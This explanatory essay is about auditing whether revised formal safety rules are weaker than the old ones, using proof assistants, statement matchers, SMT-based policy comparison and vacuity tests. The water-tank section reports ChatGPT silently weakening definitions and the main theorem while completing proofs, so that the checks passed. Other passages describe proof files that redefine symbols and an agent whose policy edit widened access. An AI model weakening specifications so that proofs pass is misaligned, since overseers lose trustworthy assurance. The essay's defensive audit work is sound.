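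Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a simpler example in which the symbol itself has a new meaning. One line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. The next states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 times 0 is 0. The file compiles, a tool that re-checks the proof accepts it, and a list of the axioms used shows nothing odd. Printing the theorem in Lean does not reveal the change either, since the output is "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel checked the statement it received, in which the plus sign meant multiplication, so this is not a soundness bug, as Rute points out.

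This still works in newer versions of Lean. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny redefined the plus sign so that Lean 4.34.1 and an independent checker both accepted "2 + 2 = 5". Another file proved the same equation without redefining the plus sign. It used a number system whose only member is zero, so every equation between its numbers is true. To catch this, a reader has to look up which number system the 2 belongs to.

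Mistakes that make a statement too strong are much easier to notice than mistakes that make it too weak. The Xena blog gives an example in which someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean but forgot that Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck. Similarly, if a drone rule were too strict, no operator could prove compliance, the drones would stay on the ground, and people would complain. A rule that is too weak makes every proof easier, so the people who work with it have no reason to complain.

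### Sixteen changes to a water-tank controller

Karazoupis and Rute set out to mislead, but a safety claim can also weaken while everyone is trying to prove it, as Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) show in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*. In their system, a pump fills an upper water tank, which drains into a lower one. A controller has to keep both tanks from overflowing while holding the lower one near a target level.

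The project began with nine files of definitions and theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle, with ten proofs still missing. The researchers used ChatGPT to look for the proofs, and nothing prevented edits to the definitions and theorems. The project grew to sixteen files and about 6,250 lines, all of which Isabelle accepted without flagging any gaps. The researchers then compared the result with the 100 named definitions and statements they had started from, and found 84 unchanged and 16 materially different.

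Some changes improved the work. Four defined terms that had been placeholders, such as the equations for the flow of water, or reorganised a requirement around them. But one new definition was unsafe because it counted a series of states as a run of the system if the system could reach each state separately, even if it could not get from one to the next. Four more changes added assumptions about the tanks and the controller, which made the safety argument sounder but limited it to fewer tanks and settings.

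Six changes affected the safety requirement and the monitor that enforces it. The requirement now applied only from time zero onwards, which matters little if the system starts then. More seriously, the edit replaced < with ≤, so the water level, which previously had to stay below the tank's capacity, could now equal it. The new monitor classified a tank filled exactly to the brim as safe, leaving no margin for a disturbance or a measurement error.

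The last two changes did the most damage. The main theorem was supposed to show that the controller meets four requirements: it prevents overflow, settles within a set time after the target changes, stays near the target, and performs acceptably for enough of the time. Here are the two versions in outline:

*Intended: if the settings are valid and this is a run of the system, then all four requirements hold.*

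*Drifted: if the settings are valid and the last three requirements hold, then all four requirements hold.*

The second version proves only that the tanks do not overflow, because it assumes the other three requirements. Its conclusion is word for word the same as before, and the project gave it a name that implied "end-to-end assurance". Listing the axioms used would not have revealed the problem, because a theorem's premises are not axioms. An auditor therefore has to compare the conditions of a rule as carefully as its conclusion.

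Woodcock and colleagues classified the changes themselves, and no outsider has checked their judgments. They also counted an item as unchanged if its own content was the same, so some of the 84 unchanged items could have a new meaning because they use one of the 16 changed ones.

To repair the project, the researchers went back to the original nine files and added a second check. Before each step, they listed the parts of each file that could change, and a separate program rejected any edit elsewhere. When they tested the program by replacing a theorem with a trivial one, it rejected the replacement, which Isabelle had accepted. With this check, they completed all ten missing proofs, but they still have to show that every real run of the controller satisfies the main theorem's assumptions.

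A limit of this kind would also suit the narrower claims that a signing authority could commit to in its entries. For example, anyone could test the claim "this version changes only the limits on gusts" by comparing the hashes of everything else. The test would not show that the new gust limits are right, but the auditor would know to examine them.

### Matching a proof to a trusted statement

The operator of a drone could also cheat by submitting a valid proof of a rule that looks the same as the authority's but means something different. The operator supplies the proof files and could redefine "person" in them, even if the authority's definition is perfect.

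Statement-matching tools are designed to prevent this. The one for Lean is comparator, documented in Reservoir's *Comparator*. A trusted file, the challenge, contains the statement without a proof. An untrusted file, the solution, should contain the same statement with a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run any program while it compiles. It then exports the results as plain data and checks that the statement, and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, is identical in the two files. Finally, it confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it.

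Rute's trick fails this test. The plus sign means addition in the challenge but multiplication in the solution, so comparator rejects the solution. The operator who redefines "person" would fail for the same reason. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a public discussion of the tool before its release, its developer Henrik Böving confirmed that comparator compares the exact form of the definitions, not just their mathematical equivalence. It may therefore reject an honest proof over a harmless difference, but that is better than letting a drone fly under the wrong rule.

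The approver must also leave no essential term for the operator to define. Comparator allows a challenge to contain blanks, which the solution fills in with its own definitions. Reservoir warns that solvers can abuse these blanks. For example, a solver asked whether a conjecture is true or false can fill in the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. If the drone rule left "person" blank, an operator could define it so that it applies to no one.

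Comparator cannot check whether the trusted statement is the right one. For the drone, the approved specification would be the challenge. If the authority has approved "person detected by the front camera", comparator will require every operator's proof to use that definition, and it will accept a valid proof for a drone that can reverse into a crowd. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists a mistaken or misleading statement in the trusted file among the problems that remain even after the strictest checks. Karazoupis obtained the six acceptances of the false Goldbach statement through an online version of comparator.

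Such mistakes may be common. In the discussion with Böving, Rute expected a large share of trusted files to contain errors. Rute had suggested extracting these files automatically from long AI-written proofs to give people less to read. Böving called this an easy trap, because whoever wrote the untrusted proof would then also have written the statement that everyone trusts.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool could close this gap completely. A machine could check whether a formal rule matches what people intended only if somebody first wrote the intention down formally, and then the same question would arise about that text. Their main example is OpenAI's claimed counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes, one of the ten results from August 2026. OpenAI supplied everything needed to run comparator, and the statement was only 223 lines long, but four weeks later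 people were still arguing over whether the result meant what OpenAI said it did. Kallel and El Louadi found no qualified specialist who had read the statement and publicly explained what it means.

Automatic tests can catch some wrong statements. Che and colleagues tested 1,527 formal statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original wording. A search for counterexamples and contradictory conditions flagged 47 statements, and 45 of those flags were correct. But even with a broader test that also flagged unnecessary conditions, the tool found only about 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, like the drone rule when "person" means somebody in front of the camera.

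An AI model that compared each statement with its original wording did much better, judging 84.5 percent of them correctly. It was weaker on graduate-level mathematics, where only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged were unfaithful. A safety specification with a detailed world model may be closer to those harder cases.

For statements that are short enough, Rute also suggests writing the statement again without relying on the original, then using the existing proof to prove the new version. An auditor could do something similar with the drone rule. A second author writes a formal rule based only on the stated purpose of keeping drones away from people, without looking at the logged rule. The auditor then tries to prove that any drone obeying the logged rule also obeys the new one. Because the logged rule redefines "person", the proof fails for somebody standing behind the drone. The method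 can miss a mistake if the second author repeats it, which is more likely if both authors start from the same library.

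## Testing whether the new specification is at least as strict as the old one

Once an auditor has both versions of a rule with every definition expanded, the next step is to check whether the new version permits anything the old one forbade. Software can often check this for every possible situation at once, so the auditor doesn't have to think of the dangerous one in advance. Amazon already does this on a large scale for the rules that control access to data in its cloud.

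### One question for a solver

The new specification N *refines* the old one O if O already permitted every behaviour that N permits:

*permitted(N) ⊆ permitted(O)*

The symbol ⊆ means "is a part of or equal to", so an unchanged rule refines itself. For formulas, refinement means that N implies O. Spichkova (2014), in *Refinement-Based Specification*, points out that any proof about a system is also a refinement proof, because the description of the system has to imply the required property. Therefore, if a drone's software implies N, and N implies O, the software implies O. Every drone with a proof for the new rule then also complies with the old one, so nobody has to check each drone separately.

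To test for refinement, the auditor looks for an exception, which is a situation that can occur, that N permits and that O forbids. With W for the world model, the question is:

*Is W ∧ N ∧ ¬O satisfiable?*

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and a formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) is a program that searches for such values in formulas about numbers, text and other common kinds of data. If the solver proves there are none, N refines O under W. Any values it finds are a *counterexample*, a concrete situation that the new rule permits and the old one forbade. Without W in the query, the solver might return a situation that cannot happen, such as a negative wind speed.

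### Wind at most 8, distance at least 12

Suppose the authority replaces the drone rule with "wind at most 8 m/s, distance at least 12 m". The old numbers were 12 and 10, so both changes look stricter. In the same form as the old rule, the new one reads:

*O: if w ≤ 12, then d ≥ 10*

*N: if w ≤ 8, then d ≥ 12*

An if-then rule forbids something only when its condition holds. N therefore permits every situation in which w > 8 or d ≥ 12, while O forbids those in which w ≤ 12 and d < 10. A distance below 10 cannot also be at least 12, so the exceptions, which N permits and O forbids, have a wind above 8 and up to 12 and a distance below 10. A solver might return a wind of 10 m/s and a distance of 3 metres. In that wind, the new rule removes the old 10-metre minimum distance between the drone and people.

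Lowering a wind limit sounds cautious because people think of it as a limit on flying. In this rule, the wind speed is only a condition for the distance requirement, so lowering it removes protection on windier days. Several other versions would pass:

| New rule | Refines the old rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If w ≤ 8, then d ≥ 12 | No | Permits a wind of 10 and a distance of 3 |
| If w ≤ 12, then d ≥ 12 | Yes | Applies in the same winds and requires more distance |
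| Throughout the flight, w ≤ 8 and d ≥ 12 | Yes | Forbids flight in stronger wind and always requires 12 metres |
| The old rule, plus "if w ≤ 8, then d ≥ 12" | Yes | Keeps the old requirement and adds another |

The drafters may well have meant two limits that apply throughout the flight, since the phrase "wind at most 8 m/s, distance at least 12 m" fits that reading just as well. If so, they would see from the counterexample that they had written something else.

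The failed version is laxer than the old rule in some cases and stricter in others. In a wind of 5 m/s, for example, the old rule allowed a distance of 11 metres and the new one does not, so neither rule implies the other. Spichkova distinguishes such unrelated requirements from those that imply an existing requirement and can replace it. Drafters can safely add an unrelated requirement to the old one, as in the last row of the table, but cannot safely replace the old one with it.

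Whether the new specification is at least as strict also depends on the other rules in force. Suppose a separate rule grounds every drone when the wind is above 12 m/s, and the authority lowers that limit to 8 m/s when it changes the specification. No drone may then fly in a wind of 10 m/s, and the new pair of rules is at least as strict as the old pair. The auditor should therefore compare all the rules that applied to the drone before the change with all those that apply after it.

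### Rules with assumptions

Most safety rules have the same structure as the drone's, an assumption A followed by a guarantee G. If the old rule is "if A(O), then G(O)" and the new one is "if A(N), then G(N)", the auditor can split the comparison into two tests:

*Coverage: A(O) implies A(N).*

*Strength: A(O) and G(N) together imply G(O).*

The new assumption must hold in every case that the old one covered, and the new guarantee must be at least as strong in those cases. The new drone rule passes the strength test because it guarantees 12 metres instead of 10. It fails the coverage test because the old rule covered winds up to 12 and the new one covers only winds up to 8. When a rule runs to several pages, testing coverage and strength separately helps the auditor find the edit that caused the failure.

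A rule that passes both tests refines the old one, but a rule can fail the coverage test and still refine it. For example, the new rule might stop applying inside locked hangars, where the world model already guarantees that nobody is within 10 metres. The direct query to the solver shows that this change makes no difference, so the auditor should run it before treating a coverage failure as a weakening.

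The world model is an assumption too, since a drone's proof holds only in situations that the model allows. Suppose the old model allows pedestrians to run at up to 8 m/s, and the new one only up to 5 m/s. The formula for wind and distance stays the same, but a drone with a proof under the new model might not avoid a faster runner. The auditor can test whether the new model allows every situation that the old one allowed, and run the main query under the old model. If both tests pass, every drone with a proof under the new rule and new model also satisfies the old rule under the old model.

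### Comparing behaviour over time

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, such as "After an emergency stop, the drone stays on the ground for 60 seconds." The auditor can't tell from a single moment whether a drone that is taking off has waited long enough, so they have to compare *traces*, the sequences of states that a system passes through. N refines O if O permits every trace that N permits.

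There may be infinitely many traces, so verification tools often compare the rules one step at a time. They treat each rule as a machine that moves between states and look for a *simulation relation*, which pairs states of the new machine with states of the old one. The starting states must form a pair. For every step the new machine can take from a paired state, the old machine must have a step that looks the same from outside and leaves the two machines in paired states. If such a relation exists, the old machine can produce every trace the new one can, so the new rule refines the old one.

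Suppose the new rule extends the wait from 60 seconds to 90. The auditor can pair a new machine that has k seconds left with an old machine that has k − 30 left, or none if k is 30 or less. Both count down together, and when the new machine allows take-off, so does the old one. If the new rule shortens the wait to 45 seconds, the new machine allows take-off while the old one still has 15 seconds left. No relation between the machines can avoid this, and the trace that leads to the early take-off is a counterexample to the claim that the new rule is at least as strict.

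A simulation relation can also be missing when the new rule is harmless. Suppose that after a low-battery warning, the old machine enters either a state that allows only landing or a state that allows only flying home, while the new machine enters a single state that allows either. Both machines permit exactly the same traces, but the old machine has no state after the warning that offers both options, so the step-by-step comparison fails.

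This method is popular because it takes little computation. For two machines with 1,000 states each, a program starts with all one million possible pairs and repeatedly deletes those that fail the test until none do. An exact comparison of traces can take far longer, because the program may have to track every set of states the old machine could be in. A machine with 20 states has about a million such sets, and one with 40 has about a trillion. The program doesn't need to track these sets if the old machine never has two possible next states for the same visible step. But the machines themselves can be enormous, since a controller with just 30 on-off switches has about a billion states.

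The auditor must also decide which details of a trace count. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that install new software on robots and record each installation. In its definition, an implementation refines the specification if, for each trace of the implementation, the specification has a trace that produces the same audit record up to that point. Differences that don't appear in the record don't matter. The paper argues informally that its system meets the specification and leaves a machine-checked proof for later. For the drone rule, the details that count would have to include at least the wind, the time and the distance to every person, since a weakening that affects only omitted details would pass the test.

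### When distance and speed vary continuously

A real drone has infinitely many possible positions and speeds. It is a *hybrid system*, meaning that it combines digital decisions with continuous motion. No algorithm can settle every comparison between two such systems, so in many cases a person or an AI system has to find a proof.

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that one system is at least as restricted as another. In their logic, system A refines system B if B can reach every state that A can. Any safety proof for B then carries over to A, and only the change needs a new proof.

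One of their examples is a car that has to stop before a certain point. In the simplest model, the controller reacts at the exact moment when the car must brake. At speed v with braking strength B, that moment comes v²/2B before the stopping point. A real controller acts only every T seconds, and the car may be accelerating at rate A in the meantime, so it has to start braking earlier by the distance

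*(A/B + 1) × (A·T²/2 + v·T).*

For example, a car travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and accelerates at 2 m/s², and its controller acts every half-second. An ideal controller would brake 40 metres before the stopping point, but this one must brake about 54 metres before it. Prebet and Platzer turn the ideal model into the realistic one in four small changes, each with its own refinement proof. One change requires that the new braking point is never later than the old one, and automatic tools can prove this whenever the acceleration, braking rate and control interval are positive. The ideal car's safety proof then applies to the realistic one.

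The method also shortened a proof about ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration. An earlier project had proved ACAS X safe using a formula that was easy to understand but too slow to evaluate in flight. Transferring that proof to an equivalent, faster formula originally took more than 200 proof commands, but takes 16 with the new method.

This technique cannot directly handle changes that add behaviour to a safe system, such as a relaxed drone rule, so the auditor would have to isolate the added behaviour and study it separately. Failing to find a proof that the new rule is at least as strict as the old one doesn't show that it is weaker, because a proof may still exist.

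AI systems can help find the proof, as ChatGPT did for the water-tank controller, because the prover checks every step. The signing authority should produce the proof and attach it to the log entry, since it knows why the change is supposed to be safe. An auditor would then only need to check the proof and confirm that it compares the right two specifications.

### How Amazon compares access policies

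At AWS, an access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny somebody an action on some resource, such as reading a file, perhaps under certain conditions. The policy allows a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Zelkova, a tool that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe, translates each policy into a formula about the user, the action and the resource:

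*(some "allow" statement matches) ∧ ¬(some "deny" statement matches)*

Zelkova compares two policies by testing whether the formula for one implies the formula for the other. In an example from Backes and colleagues, policy X lets students read a course's exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anyone read any of the course's files, except that students may not read the answers. Y allows everything that X allows, so X refines Y. Y does not refine X, because Y also lets people who are neither students nor teaching assistants read the answers.

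The translation has to reproduce details that people easily overlook. One policy in the same paper allows messages to a queue only from a particular source. A second version looks almost identical, but it checks the source only when a request names one, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving the source out. A drone rule could have the same gap if it checked the wind limit only when a wind reading was available.

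AWS began offering such comparisons to customers in November 2023 as CheckNoNewAccess. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023), security teams can automatically approve policies that pass and look more closely at the rest. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets employees start and stop only servers whose ownership label shows that employee's user name. The new version drops that condition, so it fails the check. The editing page highlights the statement that grants new access, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

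A company can also compare a new policy with a fixed upper limit instead of an earlier version. AWS's reference page for *CheckNoNewAccess* links to sample policies for this purpose. A similar baseline for drones would help with entries that have no predecessor. For example, the auditor could check each "first version" against a general rule that every aircraft must stay at least 5 metres from people.

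This check would have flagged the December 2021 change that briefly let AWS's support role read customers' files. It would also have flagged the later update that added 257 permissions to the same policy. Any added permission makes the comparison fail, so an auditor still has to decide which failures matter.

In practice, too, the comparison has to cover all the rules that apply, not just one. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user, Ace, who requests a photo from another organisation's account. The policy on the photos allows Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, and the policy on Ace allows the request. Someone who analysed only the photo policy would conclude that Ace has no access, but AWS grants the request because Ace's account can pass on the permission it received.

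Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies and compared it with the real system in about 1,500 test cases. The two agreed every time, and the tests also revealed two cases that the official documentation did not describe correctly. Such tests are important because a formula that describes a rule incorrectly can pass a strictness check even when the rule itself would fail.

### A language designed for comparison

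AWS built its newer policy language, Cedar, from constructs that a solver can always reason about in principle. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the solver compares two sets of policies by looking for a request, together with data about the users and resources, that one set allows and the other doesn't. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that returns one of four results for the new set: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. The failed drone rule would be incomparable with its predecessor.

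AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets users view their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits it into three shorter policies, one of which blocks access to private photos. The tool classifies the new set as less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The new set is a refinement of the original, so an auditor who looked only for weakenings would approve it, even though photo owners would object to losing access.

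A bug in such a tool could make a weakened rule pass. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, therefore used Lean to prove that five Cedar analyses are *sound* (a pass holds for every possible case) and *complete* (every reported counterexample is real). One of the five tests whether one policy set allows everything that another allows. The proofs also caught subtle bugs in the translation during development. Both guarantees assume that the solver works correctly and that the data is well formed (for example, that no group of users contains itself). AWS runs a separate version of the code in production and tests it daily against the verified one.

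By Torlak's account, Zelkova is sound but not complete. Its passes are reliable if the translation is right, but some of its failures may be false alarms. For an auditor, this is much better than a tool that is complete but not sound, because a person can examine a false alarm but has no reason to look at a false pass.

### Seeing every difference

One counterexample shows that a rule is weaker, but not how much weaker. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, an earlier tool designed to summarise everything that a change affects. Margrave represents each version of a policy as a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable", and combines the two diagrams.

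In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight changes that grant new access. Four of them involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. An attentive administrator would notice the problem from this list even if nobody had written a rule about teaching assistants. For the drone, a similar summary would show the auditor the full range of affected wind speeds and distances instead of the single combination of 10 m/s and 3 metres.

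Margrave's users can exclude combinations they consider impossible, as a world model does. One exclusion in the example is that nobody is both a student and a faculty member. This is risky if the combination can occur. When the university also lets relatives of faculty take courses, Margrave returns a person who belongs to both groups. Fisler and colleagues point out that a professor married to another professor would be such a person, and an auditor who had excluded that combination in advance would have missed the problem.

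Google released a verifier for another policy language in August 2026, partly because AI agents now write and rewrite such policies. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a rule allows connections to ports 80 and 443 only on production systems. An agent shortens the rule and leaves out a pair of parentheses. The verifier finds that the new version also allows connections to port 443 on every other system.

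### Speed and limits

| Tool | Documented scale and speed | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | 99% of a million sampled questions took under 160 milliseconds; about a billion calls a day by 2026 | Returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it cannot handle |
| Amazon's model for several policies | 99% of a million sampled requests took under 349 milliseconds | Tests, not a proof, support the match with the real system |
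| Cedar analysis | In eight sample applications, the solver's median time per query was under 40 milliseconds | Assumes a correct solver and well-formed data |
| Margrave | No property took more than 10 milliseconds to verify, and comparisons needed negligible time | Supports only part of its policy language |
| Google's verifier | No published timings | Returns "Inconclusive" for some custom functions; limits how deeply it searches nested data |

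An auditor has to read the result together with these limits. Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* documents a later version of Margrave, which can usually work out how large an example it needs to consider. When it can't and the user sets no limit, it checks only examples with up to six objects, so "no more solutions" doesn't rule out a larger one. It also skips unsupported commands in a router's configuration and prints a warning, so a comparison may cover only part of the rules.

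The speeds probably won't carry over to drones, because AWS policies contain no arithmetic and each decision concerns a single request. Even for AWS policies, small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Backes and colleagues found that two leading solvers could not determine whether any text fits the pattern ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b, where each asterisk stands for any characters. No text does, because every text that fits the first pattern also fits the second. AWS wrote its own solver for such cases, runs it alongside the others, and uses whichever answer comes first.

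Questions about how much a specification allows are harder still. Zelkova classifies a policy as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that this count is difficult to express in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support. An auditor who wanted to know how much more often a new drone rule would let drones approach people would face a similar problem, and would also have to account for continuous motion.

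### Where to run the check

The signing authority can run the comparison before it approves anything. Barnett and colleagues describe a similar internal tool at Amazon, which checks proposed changes to organisation-wide access limits before they take effect. It checks for new access that nobody should have and for the loss of permissions that applications need. For the drone rule, this is the best time to find an honest mistake, because the drafters can simply change the wording. But a dishonest official could skip the check or run it under a convenient world model, and outsiders would not know. The authority should therefore publish the exact query, the world model and the result in the log entry.

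A meta-contract, which limits how other contracts may change, could make the check compulsory by having the hardware reject any new specification that lacks a proof that it refines the current one. Even an authority with every valid signature could not then relax the drone rule. The hardware would only need to check the proof, not run a solver. It also would not need to store the rule's history, because a specification that refines its predecessor also refines everything the predecessor refined.

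The drawback is that rules could only become stricter. If the authority mistakenly required 1,000 metres instead of 10, the hardware would reject the correction, and the drones might never be able to fly near a town again. The test would also rule out Aarne and Petrie's example of a regime that begins with a broad ban and gradually adds exceptions. Any workable meta-contract therefore needs a separate route for justified relaxations, perhaps with more signatures and a waiting period. An attacker would try to use that route, but auditors would know which approvals to read most carefully. The whole arrangement would fail if the proof checker had a backdoor.

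Outside auditors can repeat the comparison after publication, using a different solver and their own world model. They don't need the authority's permission if the entry includes everything the rule depends on and the software is available. Cedar's tool is open source, so anyone can run it on published policies. An outside audit can prevent harm only if relaxations take effect after a delay.

Auditors who find a counterexample are in a strong position, even against an authority that disputes their methods, because a failure is much easier for other people to confirm than a pass, which requires them to trust the solver or check a long proof. They can put a wind speed of 10 m/s and a distance of 3 metres into two short formulas and see that the new rule allows a drone to fly that close to a person in that wind and the old one did not.

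## Weakenings that pass the comparison

A comparison passes when the solver finds no situation that the new rule permits but the old one forbade. Usually this means the new rule is at least as strict. But some weaker rules also pass, and an auditor needs extra tests to catch them.

### A world model that nothing satisfies

Suppose one file of the drone's world model gives the drone's mass as at least 900, meaning grams, and another gives it as at most 25, meaning kilograms. No number satisfies both conditions, so no situation fits the model. The auditor's query covers only situations that fit the model, so the solver correctly finds no counterexample, even if somebody has cut the required distance from 10 metres to 1. Every later safety proof succeeds for the same reason, even one for a program that flies straight at people.

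Such a contradiction is easy to write by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits collections of mathematical problems that researchers use to test AI provers. One problem was about an infinite word that repeats every N letters and at no smaller interval. The Lean translation mistakenly counted zero as a smaller interval. Every word trivially repeats at an interval of zero letters, so no word could meet the condition, and a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradiction without solving the problem.

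The auditor can test for this by asking the solver for any situation that satisfies the world model on its own. If there is none, the comparison is worthless. But a single solution may be strange, such as an empty field in still air, so the auditor should also confirm that the model allows each of a set of real flights, including some on gusty days and over busy streets. The records should run from take-off to landing. *FCP* (2026), a protocol for verifying AI-generated artifacts, warns that a sequence of events with no violation so far may already have no permissible continuation.

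### Rules that forbid everything or nothing

If a new rule requires the wind to be both below 8 m/s and above 9 m/s, no flight can comply. A rule that permits nothing refines every other rule, so it passes any comparison. This mistake does little damage by itself, since it only grounds the drones, but it becomes risky when the authority hurries to correct it. Every usable replacement permits more than a rule that permitted nothing, so good and bad replacements both fail the comparison. The auditor should compare the replacement with the last version under which drones could fly.

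A rule can be consistent by itself but contradict the world model. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), which uses similar comparisons to translate ordinary language into logic, describes a check for this case but reports that its software omits it.

A vacuous rule has the opposite defect. Its condition can never be met, so it forbids nothing. Suppose the authority approves a mountain delivery service's world model in which the wind is always above 12 m/s. Under that model, the rule "if w ≤ 12, then d ≥ 10" never applies. Any new rule then refines it, including one that requires no distance at all. The model is consistent, so testing it for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

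A system satisfies a requirement vacuously if some part of the requirement makes no difference to the result. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the usual example. The requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously if nobody ever sends a request. Engineers who verify chips and software have tested for vacuity since the 1990s, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial verification tools now do so routinely. For an if-then rule, the simplest test is whether the "if" part can ever happen, as in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026). For the drone, the auditor would ask the solver for a flight with a wind of at most 12 m/s.

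Vacuity can also point to a fault in the system. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) tested 207 properties of programs for industrial controllers and found two vacuous ones. One was about a second pump that the program never switched on.

A mutation test can find parts of a rule that have no effect. *Silent Success* (2026) describes Ball and Kupferman's idea that a pass is vacuous if the system would also pass a stricter specification. The auditor could change the 10 in the drone rule to 1,000 and repeat a safety proof. If the proof still succeeds, either the drone never goes near anybody or the rule never applies.

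To test the comparison, the auditor should weaken the new rule, for example by changing the 10 to a 1, and check that the solver finds a counterexample. If it doesn't, the world model may be contradictory, the old rule may be vacuous, or the tool may be broken. Each number and condition needs its own test. Even then, a world model that wrongly excludes only people behind the drone could go undetected, because the solver would still find counterexamples with people in front of the drone.

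Ammanamanchi and colleagues automated several such checks for Lean. One detects conditions that can't all be true, another finds concrete values that make a statement false, and others flag risky arithmetic. They ran the checks on 13 releases of five problem collections, about 10,000 problems in all, many of them repeated across releases. The software raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, it also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was vacuous or impossible to prove. Most of the rest flagged only possible faults, such as division by a number that might be zero. An authority could run similar checks on every draft, but people would have to review most of the warnings.

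### The same rule with a recalibrated sensor

A change to the world model can alter what a drone may do without changing the rule. Suppose the old model sets the wind speed equal to the sensor's reading, and an update sets it to 1.25 times the reading on the grounds that the sensor reads too low. At a reading of 10, the wind speed in the old model is 10 m/s, so the drone must stay 10 metres from people. In the new model it is 12.5 m/s, and the rule no longer applies.

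The old and new rules are identical, so comparing them under either model finds no difference. The auditor has to compare the old rule under the old model with the new rule under the new model, in terms of what the drone measures and does. The solver can then return a reading of 10 and a distance of 3 metres, a combination that is no longer forbidden.

That counterexample doesn't prove that the update is wrong. If the sensor reads too low, the new model is more accurate, and the old one made drones keep their distance in winds that the rule was never meant to cover. If the sensor was right, drones with valid proofs may now fly 3 metres from people in a wind of 10 m/s. Somebody has to test the sensor against another instrument. Until then, the authority could require proofs under both models, so that drones keep their distance at every reading up to 12. If the new calibration is right, this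 is stricter than necessary for readings between 9.6 and 12.

The query must keep the two models separate. If the auditor puts both into one world model, the wind has to equal both the reading and 1.25 times the reading, which is possible only at zero. The combined model is consistent, but the comparison covers only still air, so a rule that required 10 metres only in winds below 1 m/s would pass.

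*FCP* reports a real error of this kind. An early version of the protocol pooled the assumptions behind different formal readings of the same requirements. One assumption hid a disagreement between the readings and caused that version's only false assurances. The current version tests each property under the assumptions of its own reading, and it accepts only assumptions that restrict the environment. For the drone, an assumption could limit gusts or pedestrian speed, but it could not state that the drone stays away from people. The main theorem about the water tanks had a similar flaw, since it assumed three of the four requirements it was meant to prove.

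### A new rule that reveals a secret

Suppose a delivery drone broadcasts one status bit, and the old rule allows it to be 0 or 1. The new rule requires a 1 if the parcel contains medicine and a 0 otherwise. The old rule already allowed each of these broadcasts, so the new rule refines it. But a thief with a radio receiver can now tell which parcels contain medicine.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses a similar example. A system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One refinement of this system always outputs the secret.

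The distance rule is a *trace property*, so an auditor can judge each flight separately. If every flight in a set keeps its distance, so does every flight in any subset. But secrecy depends on which other flights are possible. A drone carrying medicine can safely broadcast a 1 if a drone carrying books might have done the same. If a new rule prevents the drone carrying books from broadcasting a 1, the medicine drone's broadcast reveals its cargo.

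A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on the whole set of possible traces. If T is the set of traces a system can produce, the system satisfies a trace property P when

*T ⊆ P,*

and a hyperproperty **H**, which is a collection of acceptable sets, when

*T ∈ **H**.*

If refining a system shrinks its set of traces from T to T′, then T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, so the system still satisfies P. But T′ may not be one of the sets in **H**. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties where every subset of an acceptable set is also acceptable.

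Averages can cause the same problem. Suppose rescue drones must reach callers within five minutes on average, over all possible flights. A new rule that bans the fastest routes allows no new flights, but it raises the average time.

The old broadcasting rule never guaranteed secrecy. It allowed every individual broadcast, so an operator could have built a drone that always revealed its cargo. Secrecy depended on the drones varying their broadcasts. The authority should therefore write secrecy as a separate requirement and recheck it for each new version.

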